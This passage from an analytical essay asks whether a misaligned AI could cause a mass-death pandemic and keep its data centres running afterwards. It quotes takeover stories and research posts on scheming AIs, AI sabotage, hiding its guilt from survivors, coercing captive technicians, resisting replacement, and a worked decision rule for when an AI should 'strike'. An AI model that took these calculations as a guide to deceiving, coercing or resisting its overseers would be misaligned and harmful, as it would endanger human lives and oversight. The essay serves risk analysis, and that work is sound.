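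size of the community = technicians ÷ (1 − share producing food − share doing neither job)

Suppose that 30% of the community are children, medics, guards, or people too old or ill to work. While everyone can live on stored food, perhaps another 5% have to handle it. That leaves 65% to work as technicians, so a community with 50 technicians needs about 77 people. Once the stores run out and people have to farm largely by hand, food might take 60% of the community. Only 10% could then be technicians, and supporting 50 of them would take 500 people.

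Survivors of a very deadly pandemic could live on stored food for some time. If shops, warehouses and silos held one month's food for everyone and 3% of people survived, it would feed them for almost three years, assuming that none spoiled and they could reach it all. Frozen food would spoil within days of a blackout, but grain and canned food could keep for years. Once the stored food ran out, the community would need seed, tools and land, and would do much better with fuel and fertilizer.

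Medicine is harder to replace. Many tablets keep for years, but insulin needs refrigeration, and antibiotics would run out unless somebody restarted a factory. The AI's medical advice, however good, would be little use against an infection without drugs. If a community had only two refrigeration mechanics, an infected cut could disable or kill one of them and threaten the cooling system. The workers would also need protection from the pandemic disease while it was spreading.

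The right skills would be harder to find than people. If 3% of TSMC's professionals and technicians survived, about 2,100 would be left, and most would have families to look after and no reason to return to a shut-down fab. In the hypothetical fab where three people know each of 1,000 jobs, 3% survival would leave about 913 jobs with no one left who knew how to do them.

The AI might get around some of this by instructing people as they worked. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), a story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, workers get orders through earbuds while headset cameras record what they see. That could let someone with no training replace a pump. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason for caution, because language models gave beginners little help. But those beginners used models from mid-2025, and the AI in this scenario would be more capable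 and could see every mistake as it happened.

Money might be worthless, but the AI could persuade survivors to work for it by offering expertise, such as how to clean their water, treat an illness or fix a tractor. In return, they could keep its servers running on power they were already producing for themselves. This is probably the most stable arrangement, because the workers would lose something if they stopped. It would still be fragile, since hardly anyone would want to continue it after learning that the AI had caused the pandemic.

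The AI would therefore have to keep that secret, possibly for years, while survivors asked over the radio where the disease came from. It could blame somebody else or admit part of the truth, as the AI does in Clymer's story, where its soldiers tell survivors that other AI systems would have done the same and had colder goals.

The remaining option is to force people to work. A commenter under Turchin's post thought this wouldn't be hard, because slavery worked in the past. Another replied that people might understand what was happening in time to rebel. In Clymer's scenario, the AI uses cameras and microphones to monitor everything its workers do, and anyone who talks of rebellion disappears by the next morning.

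 It would be easy to overrate this kind of surveillance. A camera can show that a technician is standing at a pump, but not always that he has left a valve slightly loose. If each of 50 captive workers had a 1% chance a year of sabotaging the site, the chance of at least one sabotage would be

1 − 0.99^50 = 39%

in the first year and about 92% over five. Killing the saboteur would also cost the AI a technician. And until it had enough robots, the guards would be people too, with the same need for food and the same reasons to change sides.

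Human workers would be most useful as a temporary workforce until robots could replace them. A workforce without children would shrink as it aged, and a child born after the pandemic would need 15 or 20 years to replace a technician. An AI that could build good robots within a few years might not need a new generation of workers.

### Who does the maintenance in published stories

In the darker of AI 2027's two endings, robots replace the human workforce. The United States uses its superintelligent AI to industrialize quickly and build large numbers of robots. The AI has little trouble arranging this because people already want the robots. Once there are enough, it releases a biological weapon, and the robots continue industrializing without interruption. Since they can do the necessary work before the attack begins, the AI never has to rely on salvaged equipment.

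An AI that waits for robots to replace its workers gives people time to build defenses against a pandemic. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. The same industry that frees an AI from its human workers could make a pandemic much less deadly, provided somebody uses it for defense in time and the second-strongest AI is on our side.

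Turchin's AI also builds robots first, but it has to do so in secret. It takes over one country through human puptets, then has robots build more robots, including humanoids to operate machinery made for people. He sees chip fabs as the main difficulty and guesses that the work may take around a year. He adds that the robotic infrastructure has to grow to a size comparable to the world economy. At the doubling time of 1.2 years that *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated for a fully automated economy, growing from 1% of the world economy to all of it would take about eight years. It is hard to imagine hiding that growth from other countries, even underground, where Turchin would put the infrastructure. Solar panels would also get no sunlight there.

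One of his commenters doubted that the AI would need to hide anything, since companies would happily buy robot-maintained data centers. Another compared the problem to the *Terminator* films. After its nuclear war, the AI Skynet has only a few drones, and in some versions it has to enslave people to build its first mass-produced robots. The commenter thought Skynet's real mistake was starting the war before it could do without human industry, which is also the AI's mistake in the gap-period scenario.

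Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a story about an AI called Sable in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The story includes a global pandemic that comes in several waves, according to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by AI in Context, which retold the story in a video. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, that they set the story close to the present because that was easier to write, and that it shows one of many routes to the same end.

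That choice makes maintenance harder for Sable, because a world close to the present has few capable robots. The page doesn't discuss who would keep the machines running. It describes another way the story could start, in which AI gradually spreads through the economy until AI systems acting together could exclude people from it. An AI in that position would already have replaced much of its human workforce and would not need salvage or captives.

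Of these writers, only Clymer has people do most of the work after the attack. When the pandemic begins, people outnumber robots by about a million to one, which would mean roughly 8,000 robots. The AI has already built bases on every major continent and stocked them with batteries, AI hardware, excavators and manufacturing machines. It has also chosen criminal groups and cult leaders it can manipulate and protected them from the disease. These people go to the bases and start making simple things such as radios, cameras and protective suits. By January 2027, only 3% of humanity is alive, and the AI's soldiers are driving through empty towns to collect more survivors. By 2029 the AI is building nuclear power plants, and by 2031 robots outnumber human laborers.

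A reader objected that the surviving 3% of humanity couldn't maintain all the industry the AI needs, so the AI would soon stop working. Three percent is about 240 million people, more than the tens of millions who may sustain AI today, so their number alone doesn't make the story implausible. But many of these people are starving, they live alone or in small groups, and hardly any would know how to run a power plant or a chip fab.

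Electricity may be a bigger weakness. The AI's hidden clusters have about as much computing power as 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw around 7 megawatts before cooling. To supply that, generators would burn more than a tanker truck of diesel a day. Clymer's list of equipment includes batteries but no generators or solar panels. Much of the AI's other work runs in its developer's data centers, which would presumably shut down as their crews died. Even with months of preparation, the AI would have to get through its first winter with failing power, far less computing power than before, and a workforce of gangsters and cult members. Clymer doesn't offer the story as a prediction, and warns that his guesses are "probably wildly off".

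## Would an AI capable of this fail to see that it was destroying itself?

An AI able to plan a pandemic would almost certainly know that people run the power stations. It might still release a pathogen if it overestimated its chance of surviving without them, if it expected its developers to shut it down soon and had little to lose, or if it didn't intend to kill so many people.

People who call the scenario incoherent could mean three things. They could mean that it contradicts itself and so couldn't happen. They could mean that it contradicts the AI's aims, because no AI that wanted to control the future would destroy the computers it runs on. Or they could mean that an AI able to outwit its developers is unlikely to miss that it needs people to repair its cooling pumps.

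A self-defeating act can still happen, so only a contradiction would rule this scenario out, and it contains none. In the gap period, an AI would be able to cause a pandemic but not to survive it. Whether causing one would defeat the AI's own aims depends on what those aims are and what else it could do. Whether it could fail to see that it was destroying itself depends partly on how well AI systems judge their own abilities, which researchers have begun to measure.

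### The argument that killing everyone is suicide

AI Impacts set out the conflict with the AI's own aims in its reply to Yudkowsky. The argument has three premises:

- An AI that wants to take over has long-term goals, and it has to survive to keep pursuing them.
- Killing everyone would end the maintenance that keeps it running.
- An AI that has never done this maintenance itself can't be confident that it could, so it would be gambling its future on untested skills.

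AI Impacts concludes that killing everyone before securing its whole supply chain would be a poor way for an AI to gain lasting power, because it would risk destroying itself too.

One of the four objections the post answers is that a clever enough AI might work out how to do everything itself. AI Impacts agrees that it might, but thinks it would need to practice before it could be sure. Even robots with perfect hands wouldn't be enough, because most people have good hands and would still find the necessary skills hard to learn.

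The AI could practice making chips or running its own power grid before it attacked, but people would probably notice, because this is much easier to detect than lies about its intentions. AI Impacts adds that somebody might ask the AI to prove that it could rebuild itself, for example by designing self-replicating spacecraft, and that this request would be obviously dangerous.

Another objection is that the AI could enslave or persuade the skilled workers until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts replies that the AI would need all the relevant people to cooperate, which is much harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing. This reply is good if the AI wants to keep the whole chip industry, but weaker if it would settle for a single site and a few dozen technicians.

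Finally, the AI might not care whether it dooms itself. AI Impacts accepts that this could be true of an AI without long-term goals, but such an AI would also have less reason to kill everyone. The usual argument for expecting AI takeover is that almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more power and resources. AI Impacts still doesn't dismiss the possibility, since some people kill others and themselves.

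A commenter complained that the post makes no effort to "think from the AI's perspective", and thought it had missed several obvious partial solutions that an AI trying to solve these problems would look for. One possibility is that the AI could run for years on salvaged chips and solar panels. It then wouldn't have to master chipmaking before the pandemic, as long as it was fairly confident of mastering it afterwards. This would still be a gamble, but a less reckless one than AI Impacts suggests.

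Other readers disagreed about what kind of AI to imagine. One assumed that it would already be independent of people. Another imagined a much weaker AI, a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 AI agent told by its creator to destroy humanity. This AI plays the part of a villain without thinking ahead. It gains control of enough computing, communications and power to wreck society. Later it needs maintenance and tries to contact the right people, but nobody answers. The commenter compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war.

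Both readers could be right, because they are imagining AIs of very different ability. A more capable AI is less likely to make this mistake, but an AI may not need to be very capable to do terrible damage.

### Strike now or wait

AI Impacts considers the gamble unacceptable, but an AI with no better option might accept it. An AI that cared only about ending up in control should strike if

*p*(now) > *s* × *p*(later)

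where *p*(now) is the chance of success it believes it has today, *p*(later) is the chance it expects to have if it waits, and *s* is the chance that it will still exist by then with the same aims. Success has to include what happens after the pandemic. The AI must keep running, or leave the world to another AI that shares its aims.

Suppose an AI gives itself a 5% chance of succeeding if it strikes today and expects a 40% chance in a few years, when robots can do more of the work. If its developers are so likely to replace it that *s* is only 5%, waiting is worth 0.05 × 40%, or 2%. Because 5% is more than 2%, the AI strikes now. It will probably destroy itself, but it hasn't made an error, given its aims and situation. If *s* were 50%, waiting would be worth 20%, and the AI would hold back.

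*Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why *s* might be low. Training could change an AI's aims by accident, developers could change them on purpose, and a company could abandon the model for a better one. According to the essay, an AI would weigh the rate of this "goal decay" against the rate at which its chances improve to find the best time to act.

In an invented example, the AI's chance of success starts at 5% and rises by 5 percentage points a year, while it loses its opportunity at a steady rate *d*. A plan to strike after *t* years is then worth

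(5% + 5% × *t*) × *e*^(−*dt*)

which is highest when *t* = 1/*d* − 1. If *d* is 0.25, which means a 22% risk of losing the opportunity in the first year, the AI does best to wait three years, and the plan is worth 9.4%. If *d* is 1 or more, which means a first-year risk of at least 63%, it does best to strike immediately.

Slow progress in robotics makes waiting less attractive. If robots needed ten years to replace human workers, and the AI had a 50% chance each year of being replaced by a newer model, it would have about a 0.1% chance (0.5^10) of lasting until then. An attempt today with a 1% chance of success would give it better odds than waiting, even if success were certain in the tenth year.

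The rule covers only two options, striking and waiting. A commenter on the essay pointed out that people rarely consider taking over the world, and that an AI weaker than everyone else combined would probably first try other ways of getting what it wanted, such as bargaining. A pandemic would have to look better to the AI than all of these alternatives.

### Six routes to the same disaster

An AI could come to cause the pandemic in at least six ways, which require it to believe and want very different things.

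| Route | What the AI has to believe | What it has to want |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being shut down or replaced | A poor chance now is better than none later | A future shaped by its own aims |
| A short horizon | The pandemic will bring it something soon | A quick reward, and little after that |
| An aim that doesn't need the AI to survive | The deaths will achieve the aim | A result that lasts without it |
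| Many AIs, none intending the total | Its own part will do limited harm or none | To finish its own task or plan |
| A limited attack or threat that spreads | The outbreak will stay small | Leverage, or a limited number of deaths |
| A mistake about maintenance | It can manage without most of the workers | To survive and stay in control |

### Little to lose

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) concerns AIs that expect their developers to replace them. A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its aims while working towards them, and Redwood calls one early if it has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

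An early scheming AI could hope that a successor would take over and serve its aims, but Redwood doubts that it could count on this. A new model might have quite different aims, especially if its developers changed the training data. The early AI could try to pass on its aims by interfering with the new model's training. But it would have to do this in secret, and its developers had already failed to give an AI the aims they wanted even though they could work openly.

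*Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?*, a post on an online forum, considers an AI of roughly human ability whose goal is best served by destroying humanity. It argues that such an AI should act while it can. The AI would probably fail, but the potential gain might be so large that even a small chance of success would justify trying. The post describes a failed plan that "only" kills 100,000 people, and expresses the hope that this would make everyone else more careful.

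In Redwood's own story, by contrast, an AI called CoCo-Q would love to dominate the future but knows in March 2028 that it isn't capable enough. It commits small acts of sabotage against safety research and finds several security holes in its data center. None is promising enough to be worth the risk of getting caught, so it never attempts a takeover. In December its developers deploy a more capable misaligned model, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

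Under the decision rule, an early AI should be patient only if it gains something by waiting. Redwood wants to create that incentive by paying early schemers to cooperate. A company would donate money to a foundation that represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal that it was misaligned, stop its sabotage, report the security holes it knew about, and not try to take over.

A reader's comment on *Making deals with early schemers* shows how this could change the AI's decision. The reader imagines an AI that wants paperclips and can make 10 by cooperating with people or 100 by defeating them. If a failed attack leaves it with none, it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 10%, so a 5% gamble no longer looks worthwhile. An AI that cared less about each extra paperclip would need better odds. If its satisfaction grew with the square root of the number of paperclips,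 100 would be worth 10 to it and 10 would be worth about 3.2, so it would need a chance above about 32%.

Deals with AIs may be hard to arrange. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that a company may not have the authority to promise an AI what it wants, and that people can't immediately check whether an AI is keeping a promise not to take over. If AI improves very quickly, there may also be little time between models too weak to be worth making a deal with and models too powerful to accept one.

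The evidence that an AI would fight replacement in this way consists of arguments and stories. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revisits the shutdown of Agent-4, the misaligned AI in AI 2027, because the group thinks it's plausible that Agent-4 wouldn't "go down without a fight". This is an informed guess about an AI much more capable than CoCo-Q.

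Fear of replacement also does more to explain why an AI might gamble than why it would choose a pandemic as the gamble. One reader of Redwood's post expected an AI to copy itself out of the company, get computing power with money or by hacking, and try to improve itself. That plan works much better while people are still maintaining the data centers.

A pandemic would make more sense to an AI that feared rivals, because it could stop the people building them. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a similar motive for a superintelligence, since people who have built one could build another. An early AI with a few solar-powered computers and some robots might accept losing nearly all its compute to prevent that. Without those computers and robots, it would probably be destroying itself to stop a competitor.

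### Aims that end with the pandemic

An AI that valued only the next few weeks would have no reason to avoid a grid failure next year. Suppose each month of delay halves the value it places on a reward. A reward six months away is then worth 0.5^6, or 1.6%, of its full value, so the AI would lose very little by shutting down after six months.

But the same impatience would also discourage the AI from causing a pandemic. If the project took six months, the AI would also value the result at only 1.6% of its full worth, and would almost certainly find something quicker to do. A short horizon is more plausible in an AI that joins near the end or carries out someone else's plan one step at a time.

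The taxonomy of barriers describes two kinds of AI that might behave this way. Reward seekers mainly want things like a high score in training and have little ambition to take over. Other AIs might have a jumble of drives that change with context. Such an AI could help with a dangerous project in one setting without connecting it to anything it wanted in another. The taxonomy presents both kinds as possibilities and gives no example of either causing serious harm.

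An AI whose aim didn't require its own survival could foresee losing its compute and go ahead anyway. Killing people might be its ultimate aim, or it might be serving a person with that aim. AI Impacts' argument doesn't apply in either case, because the AI wouldn't need to keep running after achieving its aim.

Few aims are like that, because most are safer if somebody is left to protect the result. Redwood mentions animal welfare as a cause that a misaligned AI might care about. An AI that wanted to end factory farming might think that a pandemic would achieve this, but many of the animals would starve in their sheds, and any people who survived could start farming again with no AI to stop them.

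The exceptions are aims that the deaths themselves would satisfy. There seems to be no public evidence that an AI has developed such an aim on its own. ChaosGPT had such an aim only because its creator gave it one, so a malicious person may be the most likely source.

### More deaths than any AI intended

Several AIs could also cause a pandemic through their combined work without any of them intending to. In an organization that ran on AI agents, one agent might do research, another might order supplies and a third might schedule the laboratory, each seeing only its own task and trying only to finish it. During 2026, AI agents from leading companies repeatedly went beyond their instructions, so people can't assume that each agent would stay within its task.

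It is still hard to see how such a muddle could produce a very deadly pathogen, because something has to keep a long and difficult project on course. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Vermeer takes a similar view of extinction.

A more believable version involves several AIs that each intend some harm. Suppose five rival AIs each plan an attack that would remove 10% of the workforce, a loss each has calculated it can survive. One attack might set off the others, because every misaligned AI would expect people to start looking for it. If all five attacked and the losses were independent, 0.9^5, or 59%, of the workforce would be left. In the earlier example of five control rooms, all five had enough operators only about 10% of the time at that level of staffing. The combined attacks could therefore bring down the grid even if each AI was right that it could survive its own attack.

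A single AI could make a similar error if it meant only to frighten people or weaken one country. Threatening a pandemic would leave its maintenance crews alive, but people might not believe the threat, because carrying it out would destroy the AI too. The AI might then release a pathogen to show that it was serious.

A small error in the AI's forecast could have enormous consequences. Let *R* be the average number of people that each infected person goes on to infect. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and an outbreak that starts with 10 cases reaches an average total of

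10 ÷ (1 − *R*)

With *R* at 0.9, that is 100 cases. If *R* is above 1 and nobody takes precautions, the attack rate *a* can reach the level at which

*a* = 1 − *e*^(−*R* × *a*)

With *R* at 1.5, *a* is 58%. An AI that expected an *R* of 0.9 and got 1.5 would have planned for about 100 infections and could cause more than 4.5 billion. People would take precautions, so the real total would probably be lower. The AI would find it very hard to measure *R* in advance without starting an outbreak.

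This route requires less of the AI than the others. The AI could know that it needs workers and intend to keep them. It would only have to misjudge how a new disease spreads, which human experts also find hard to predict. No direct evidence supports this route or the others.

### Would it miss so plain a fact?

Writing about AI takeover often sets aside the possibility that an AI misjudges maintenance. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI that tries to take over acts rationally and judges its chances fairly well, though it adds that one could relax these assumptions.

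Any chatbot can explain that power stations need workers, but estimating how long an AI could last with fewer of them is much harder. A grid that had lost half its staff might run for a few weeks or for more than a year, and nobody has tested whether a few robots could keep a data center going. An AI could therefore read everything written on the subject and still wrongly conclude that it would survive.

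Suppose that an AI gives itself a 50% chance of success if it strikes now and a 30% chance if it waits. The rule tells it to strike. But the 50% is only its chance of overcoming human resistance, because it has taken for granted that it can keep its computers running afterwards. If the true chance of that is 1%, its real chance of success is

0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5%

and it should have waited. It has applied the rule correctly to a number that is a hundred times too high.

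Current models make this type of error. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it completed the task and lost $1 if it failed, so it expected to make

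*p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = (2*p* − 1) × $1

if its chance of success was *p*. The researchers chose tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average, but a model that believed it had an 80% chance would expect 60 cents per contract.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their beliefs, but that the models overestimated their chances of success. Some learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. An AI that caused a pandemic would get only one attempt, so it couldn't learn this way.

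Later models were also overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had three leading models each judge software repairs made by another copy of the same model.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. An AI that searched for flaws in its own plan might therefore do better than one that only checked whether the plan looked sound.

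Smaller models' predictions about themselves can be even less informative. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small model that completed about 20% of a set of simulated household tasks. In one test of 64 tasks, it estimated its chance of success at exactly 50% before every task.

These experiments show that an AI can be good at a job and bad at predicting whether it will succeed. They are only indirect evidence about a pandemic, because the tasks were short and mostly involved code, and an AI able to cause a pandemic would be more capable than these models. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting their own success, although the Claude models seemed to be improving.

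Overconfidence would also make the pandemic harder to cause. Suppose the project has ten steps at which people might catch the AI. If the AI thinks it has a 95% chance of getting through each one, it expects about a 60% chance of finishing undetected. If the true chance per step is 70%, its chance of finishing undetected is only 2.8%. Barkan and colleagues think that poor self-knowledge currently limits several of the risks from misaligned AI for similar reasons. This is probably the best argument that the scenario needs an unlikely mix of skill and poor self-knowledge.

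But an AI gets far more practice at some things than at others. It would learn about biology from failed experiments and about how people monitor it from years of ordinary work, but it would have no such way to learn what happens when most of the workers at a power station die. As AI Impacts noted, people would probably notice if it tried to practice running everything itself. It could therefore be very skilled at causing the pandemic and quite wrong about whether it would survive afterwards.

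*Can the AI afford to wait?* suggests that the first AI able to attempt a takeover may be superhuman at many tasks and still worse than people at many others. One commenter on the essay expected some AIs to break out early whether or not it was rational. But another guessed that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently taking power would be quite rational overall, and that reckless attempts would come from weaker AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly think, in *Will there be warning shots?* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, that a superintelligence wouldn't make clumsy mistakes and that an early disaster would almost certainly come from a "much dumber AI".

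A weaker AI of that kind could be enough for this scenario, because it only needs to be able to cause a pandemic, with whatever help it can get, and doesn't need a realistic chance of taking power. Such an AI seems very unlikely to forget that it depends on people. It is much more plausible that it would know this but underestimate how badly it would cope without them.

The number of misaligned AIs matters too. If there were 100 of them, and each independently had a 1% chance of making this mistake and acting on it, the chance that at least one would do so is

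1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

The first AI to attack would also tend to be one that greatly overrated its chances, since more realistic AIs would still be waiting. These numbers are invented, and real AI systems might not make their mistakes independently. In the software repairs that Kaddour and colleagues studied, the three models agreed beforehand on whether each repair would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. An AI that asked other AIs to check its plan for surviving a pandemic might find that they all expected it to work.

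## Who would survive, and could they recover?

People would probably outlast the AI unless the disease killed nearly everyone. The AI's computers stop as soon as they lose power. People need water, food and shelter, and for most of history they got these without electricity, though there were far fewer of them.

| Version of the scenario | People | The AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody is left | Probably stops within days to months, so neither lasts, unless the AI can live on salvage |
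| Mass death | Many survive the disease, but hunger could kill many more | Probably stops, unless survivors or robots maintain a site for it |
| Lost crews | Nearly everyone survives | May lose power for weeks or months, and could restart when crews return |

### Would losing half of humanity stop industry?

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez considers a pandemic that kills half of humanity but leaves roads, buildings and power lines intact. She defines collapse as nearly all of the world's food, water, power, transport, communications and government systems failing together for more than six months.

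One expert told Rodriguez that some researchers expect the economy to collapse if 40% or more of people have died or stopped working, but she couldn't find a written source. The earlier example, with 58% of the workforce missing, would be well past that point. Rodriguez thinks four billion survivors would keep essential systems running in at least some places, and most of the experts she spoke to agreed.

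One commenter thought a worldwide collapse made no sense in this case, because half as many people would need half as much food, and they could farm the best half of the land and pump the best half of the oil wells. Food and energy make up only about 15% of the world economy, the commenter added, and much of that goes on luxuries. Another commenter replied that workers wouldn't turn up during a pandemic that was on course to kill half of humanity, and had concluded after looking into it that soldiers couldn't replace them.

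The two commenters disagree about absenteeism, which nobody has measured for a disease this deadly. Survivors may keep the AI's data centers running along with everything else if they go back to work, but otherwise the AI probably loses its electricity and people face a famine. Rodriguez guesses that in a full collapse, fighting and hunger would reduce the four billion survivors to between 10 million and 100 million. The commenter who doubted the collapse also strongly disagreed with this guess, pointing out that the Black Death didn't reduce food production per survivor.

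### Food without electricity

Some research on famine is more hopeful. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, by Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, assumes that all electrical machines stop and that farm output falls by about 60%, to roughly preindustrial levels. If people halved food waste and stopped using edible crops for animal feed or fuel, they could still grow 115% of the food everyone needs.

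Food production would be uneven, though. Without industry, North America could grow 5,500 kilocalories per person per day, but Europe only 1,300 and Africa 1,800. Cole and colleagues calculate that 440 million people might have to move to other continents, and think sailing ships could transport them. During a pandemic, those ships would also carry the disease. Cole and colleagues think that with extra food from fishing, crop waste and newly cleared land, people probably wouldn't have to move to another continent.

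A later study, *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023), estimates smaller losses. It used a statistical model of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. In the model, yields fell by 15–37% in the first year, while farmers could still ration their fuel, fertilizer and pesticides, and by 35–48% once these ran out. Moersdorf and colleagues say the real losses would probably be larger, because the model leaves out improved crop varieties. They list an extreme pandemic among the possible causes of such a breakdown.

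Neither study subtracts the people a pandemic would kill. If yields fall by a share *y* and a share *d* of people die, the harvest per survivor compared with today is

(1 − *y*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If crop yields fell by 48% (*y*) and 30% of people died (*d*), the harvest per survivor would be 74% of today's harvest per person, which could be enough if less of it were fed to animals. If 50% of people died, it would be 104%. Both figures assume that the survivors could farm all the land, many of them by hand and for the first time.

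They would also have to live until the harvest. Cole and colleagues estimate that the world has about four months of stored food, ranging from under two months in Africa to 13 in Oceania. If 30% of people died, four months of food would last the survivors nearly six, which might be just enough in many places if people shared it. Storing several years' worth in advance would be too expensive to be worthwhile, according to *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*.

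*Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) similarly concludes that nearly everyone could have water, shelter, medicine and transport in the short and medium term. These studies show what is technically possible. Cole and colleagues explicitly leave out economics and politics, which have both played a large part in most famines. David Denkenberger worked on all of the studies described here and advised Rodriguez, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

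### How few survivors would be enough

Even a terrible famine would probably leave enough people to continue the species. Rodriguez estimates that this would take at least 100 to 1,000 people, including enough of both sexes. In her most extreme case, a war with nuclear and biological weapons destroys much of the infrastructure, cools the climate and kills 99.99% of people, leaving about 800,000 survivors.

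Survivors would have plenty of leftover goods, limited mostly by spoilage. By one estimate, gasoline would last about five years and diesel about ten. If the survivors lived in groups of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, a group would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire in England to find another group.

To see how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction, she supposes that the survivors live in *n* groups, each with a chance *q* of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

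*q*^*n*

| How 800,000 survivors live | Chance that each group dies out | Chance that all do |
|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 0.03% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 0.02% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

Rodriguez considers 90% the highest reasonable figure for a group of 10,000, and 80% for a group of 100,000. She concludes that extinction is fairly unlikely in this case. (One sentence near the end of her post has "fairly likely", but as a commenter pointed out, this looks like a slip.) She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. RAND's Vermeer was more hopeful and thought a few thousand could be enough.

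Independence is the assumption least likely to hold in a pandemic, because a disease can travel from one group to another. If there were a 5% chance that it eventually reached and killed every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. But a pandemic alone wouldn't cool the climate or burn the warehouses, so its survivors would start with more than the survivors she considers. She calls her work a first step, and spent only an hour or so on several parts of it.

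Surviving is much easier than recovering. A 2021 interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, includes her view that as few as 300 people could restore the world's population. It would take a long time. A population that grows at a steady yearly rate *r* goes from *N*₀ to *N* people in

ln(*N* ÷ *N*₀) ÷ *r*

years. At 1% a year, 800,000 people would need about 920 years to become eight billion. They might rebuild power stations long before that, but her 2020 analysis doesn't try to estimate when, or whether, they would recover modern technology. An AI waiting for these people to make new chips would probably wait for centuries.

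### Islands that close in time

An island that kept the disease out could avoid most of this. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) ranked 20 island states with more than 250,000 people each. According to New Zealand Geographic's *Aotearoa's ark*, Australia came first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland, and the others were well behind.

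COVID-19 provides some support for the idea that islands fare better in a pandemic. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands and 194.3 elsewhere. But studies disagree about how much border closures helped. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* cites a study that found no evidence in favor of them.

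To keep the disease out, an island must close its border before the first infected person arrives, and Boyd and Wilson note that their ranking doesn't measure how fast a country could do this. Suppose that 10,000 people arrive each day and one traveler in 100,000 is infected. The chance that at least one infected person has arrived is about 10% after one day and 75% after two weeks. An island that waited for proof that the disease was very deadly might close too late.

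An island that closes its borders also loses trade. Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents and found that Australia was the country most often described as resilient, but that it would still struggle without imported medicine, fuel and fertilizer. They add that much of this research comes from a small group that focuses on Australia and New Zealand, and Matt Boyd is a member of both teams.

If Australia and New Zealand kept the disease out, more than 30 million people would survive there, far more than humanity would need to avoid extinction. Power stations and data centers there would also keep their workers, so a copy of the AI in Sydney might keep running after the copies in Virginia stopped. It would have no new chips and few spare parts, and people would shut it down once they discovered that it had designed the disease.

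### Reactors with nobody in charge

Nuclear power stations could also harm survivors after shutting down. Rodriguez counts about 440 civilian nuclear reactors. Automatic systems should shut them down and keep water moving around the fuel, but some of these systems need backup generators, which would eventually run out of diesel or break. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactors melted down within days after a tsunami cut off their power, even though engineers were trying to cool them.

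Time makes a reactor safer. A standard approximation for the heat that fuel still produces *t* seconds after shutdown, as a share of full power, is

0.066 × (*t*^−0.2 − (*t* + *T*)^−0.2)

where *T* is how many seconds the reactor had been running. A large reactor that produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year would still produce about 14 megawatts a day after shutdown, enough to boil away 540 tonnes of water daily. After a month it would be about 4 megawatts, or 160 tonnes. Shutting a reactor down a month before losing its crew would therefore make it much easier to cool. Used fuel in storage pools needs water too.

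Rodriguez says she doesn't have a good sense of how likely meltdowns would be, and her short passage on reactors is no substitute for an engineering study. But a crude upper limit suggests that meltdowns wouldn't kill everyone. She cites an estimate that Chernobyl contaminated under 60,000 square miles. If all 440 reactors each contaminated that much land, with no overlap, they would cover a little less than half of the world's land. Only a small part of that would be deadly, and the areas would overlap because many reactors are close together. Survivors near a reactor could be in serious danger, but most of Australia would probably stay clean.

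### Estimates for a takeover that succeeds

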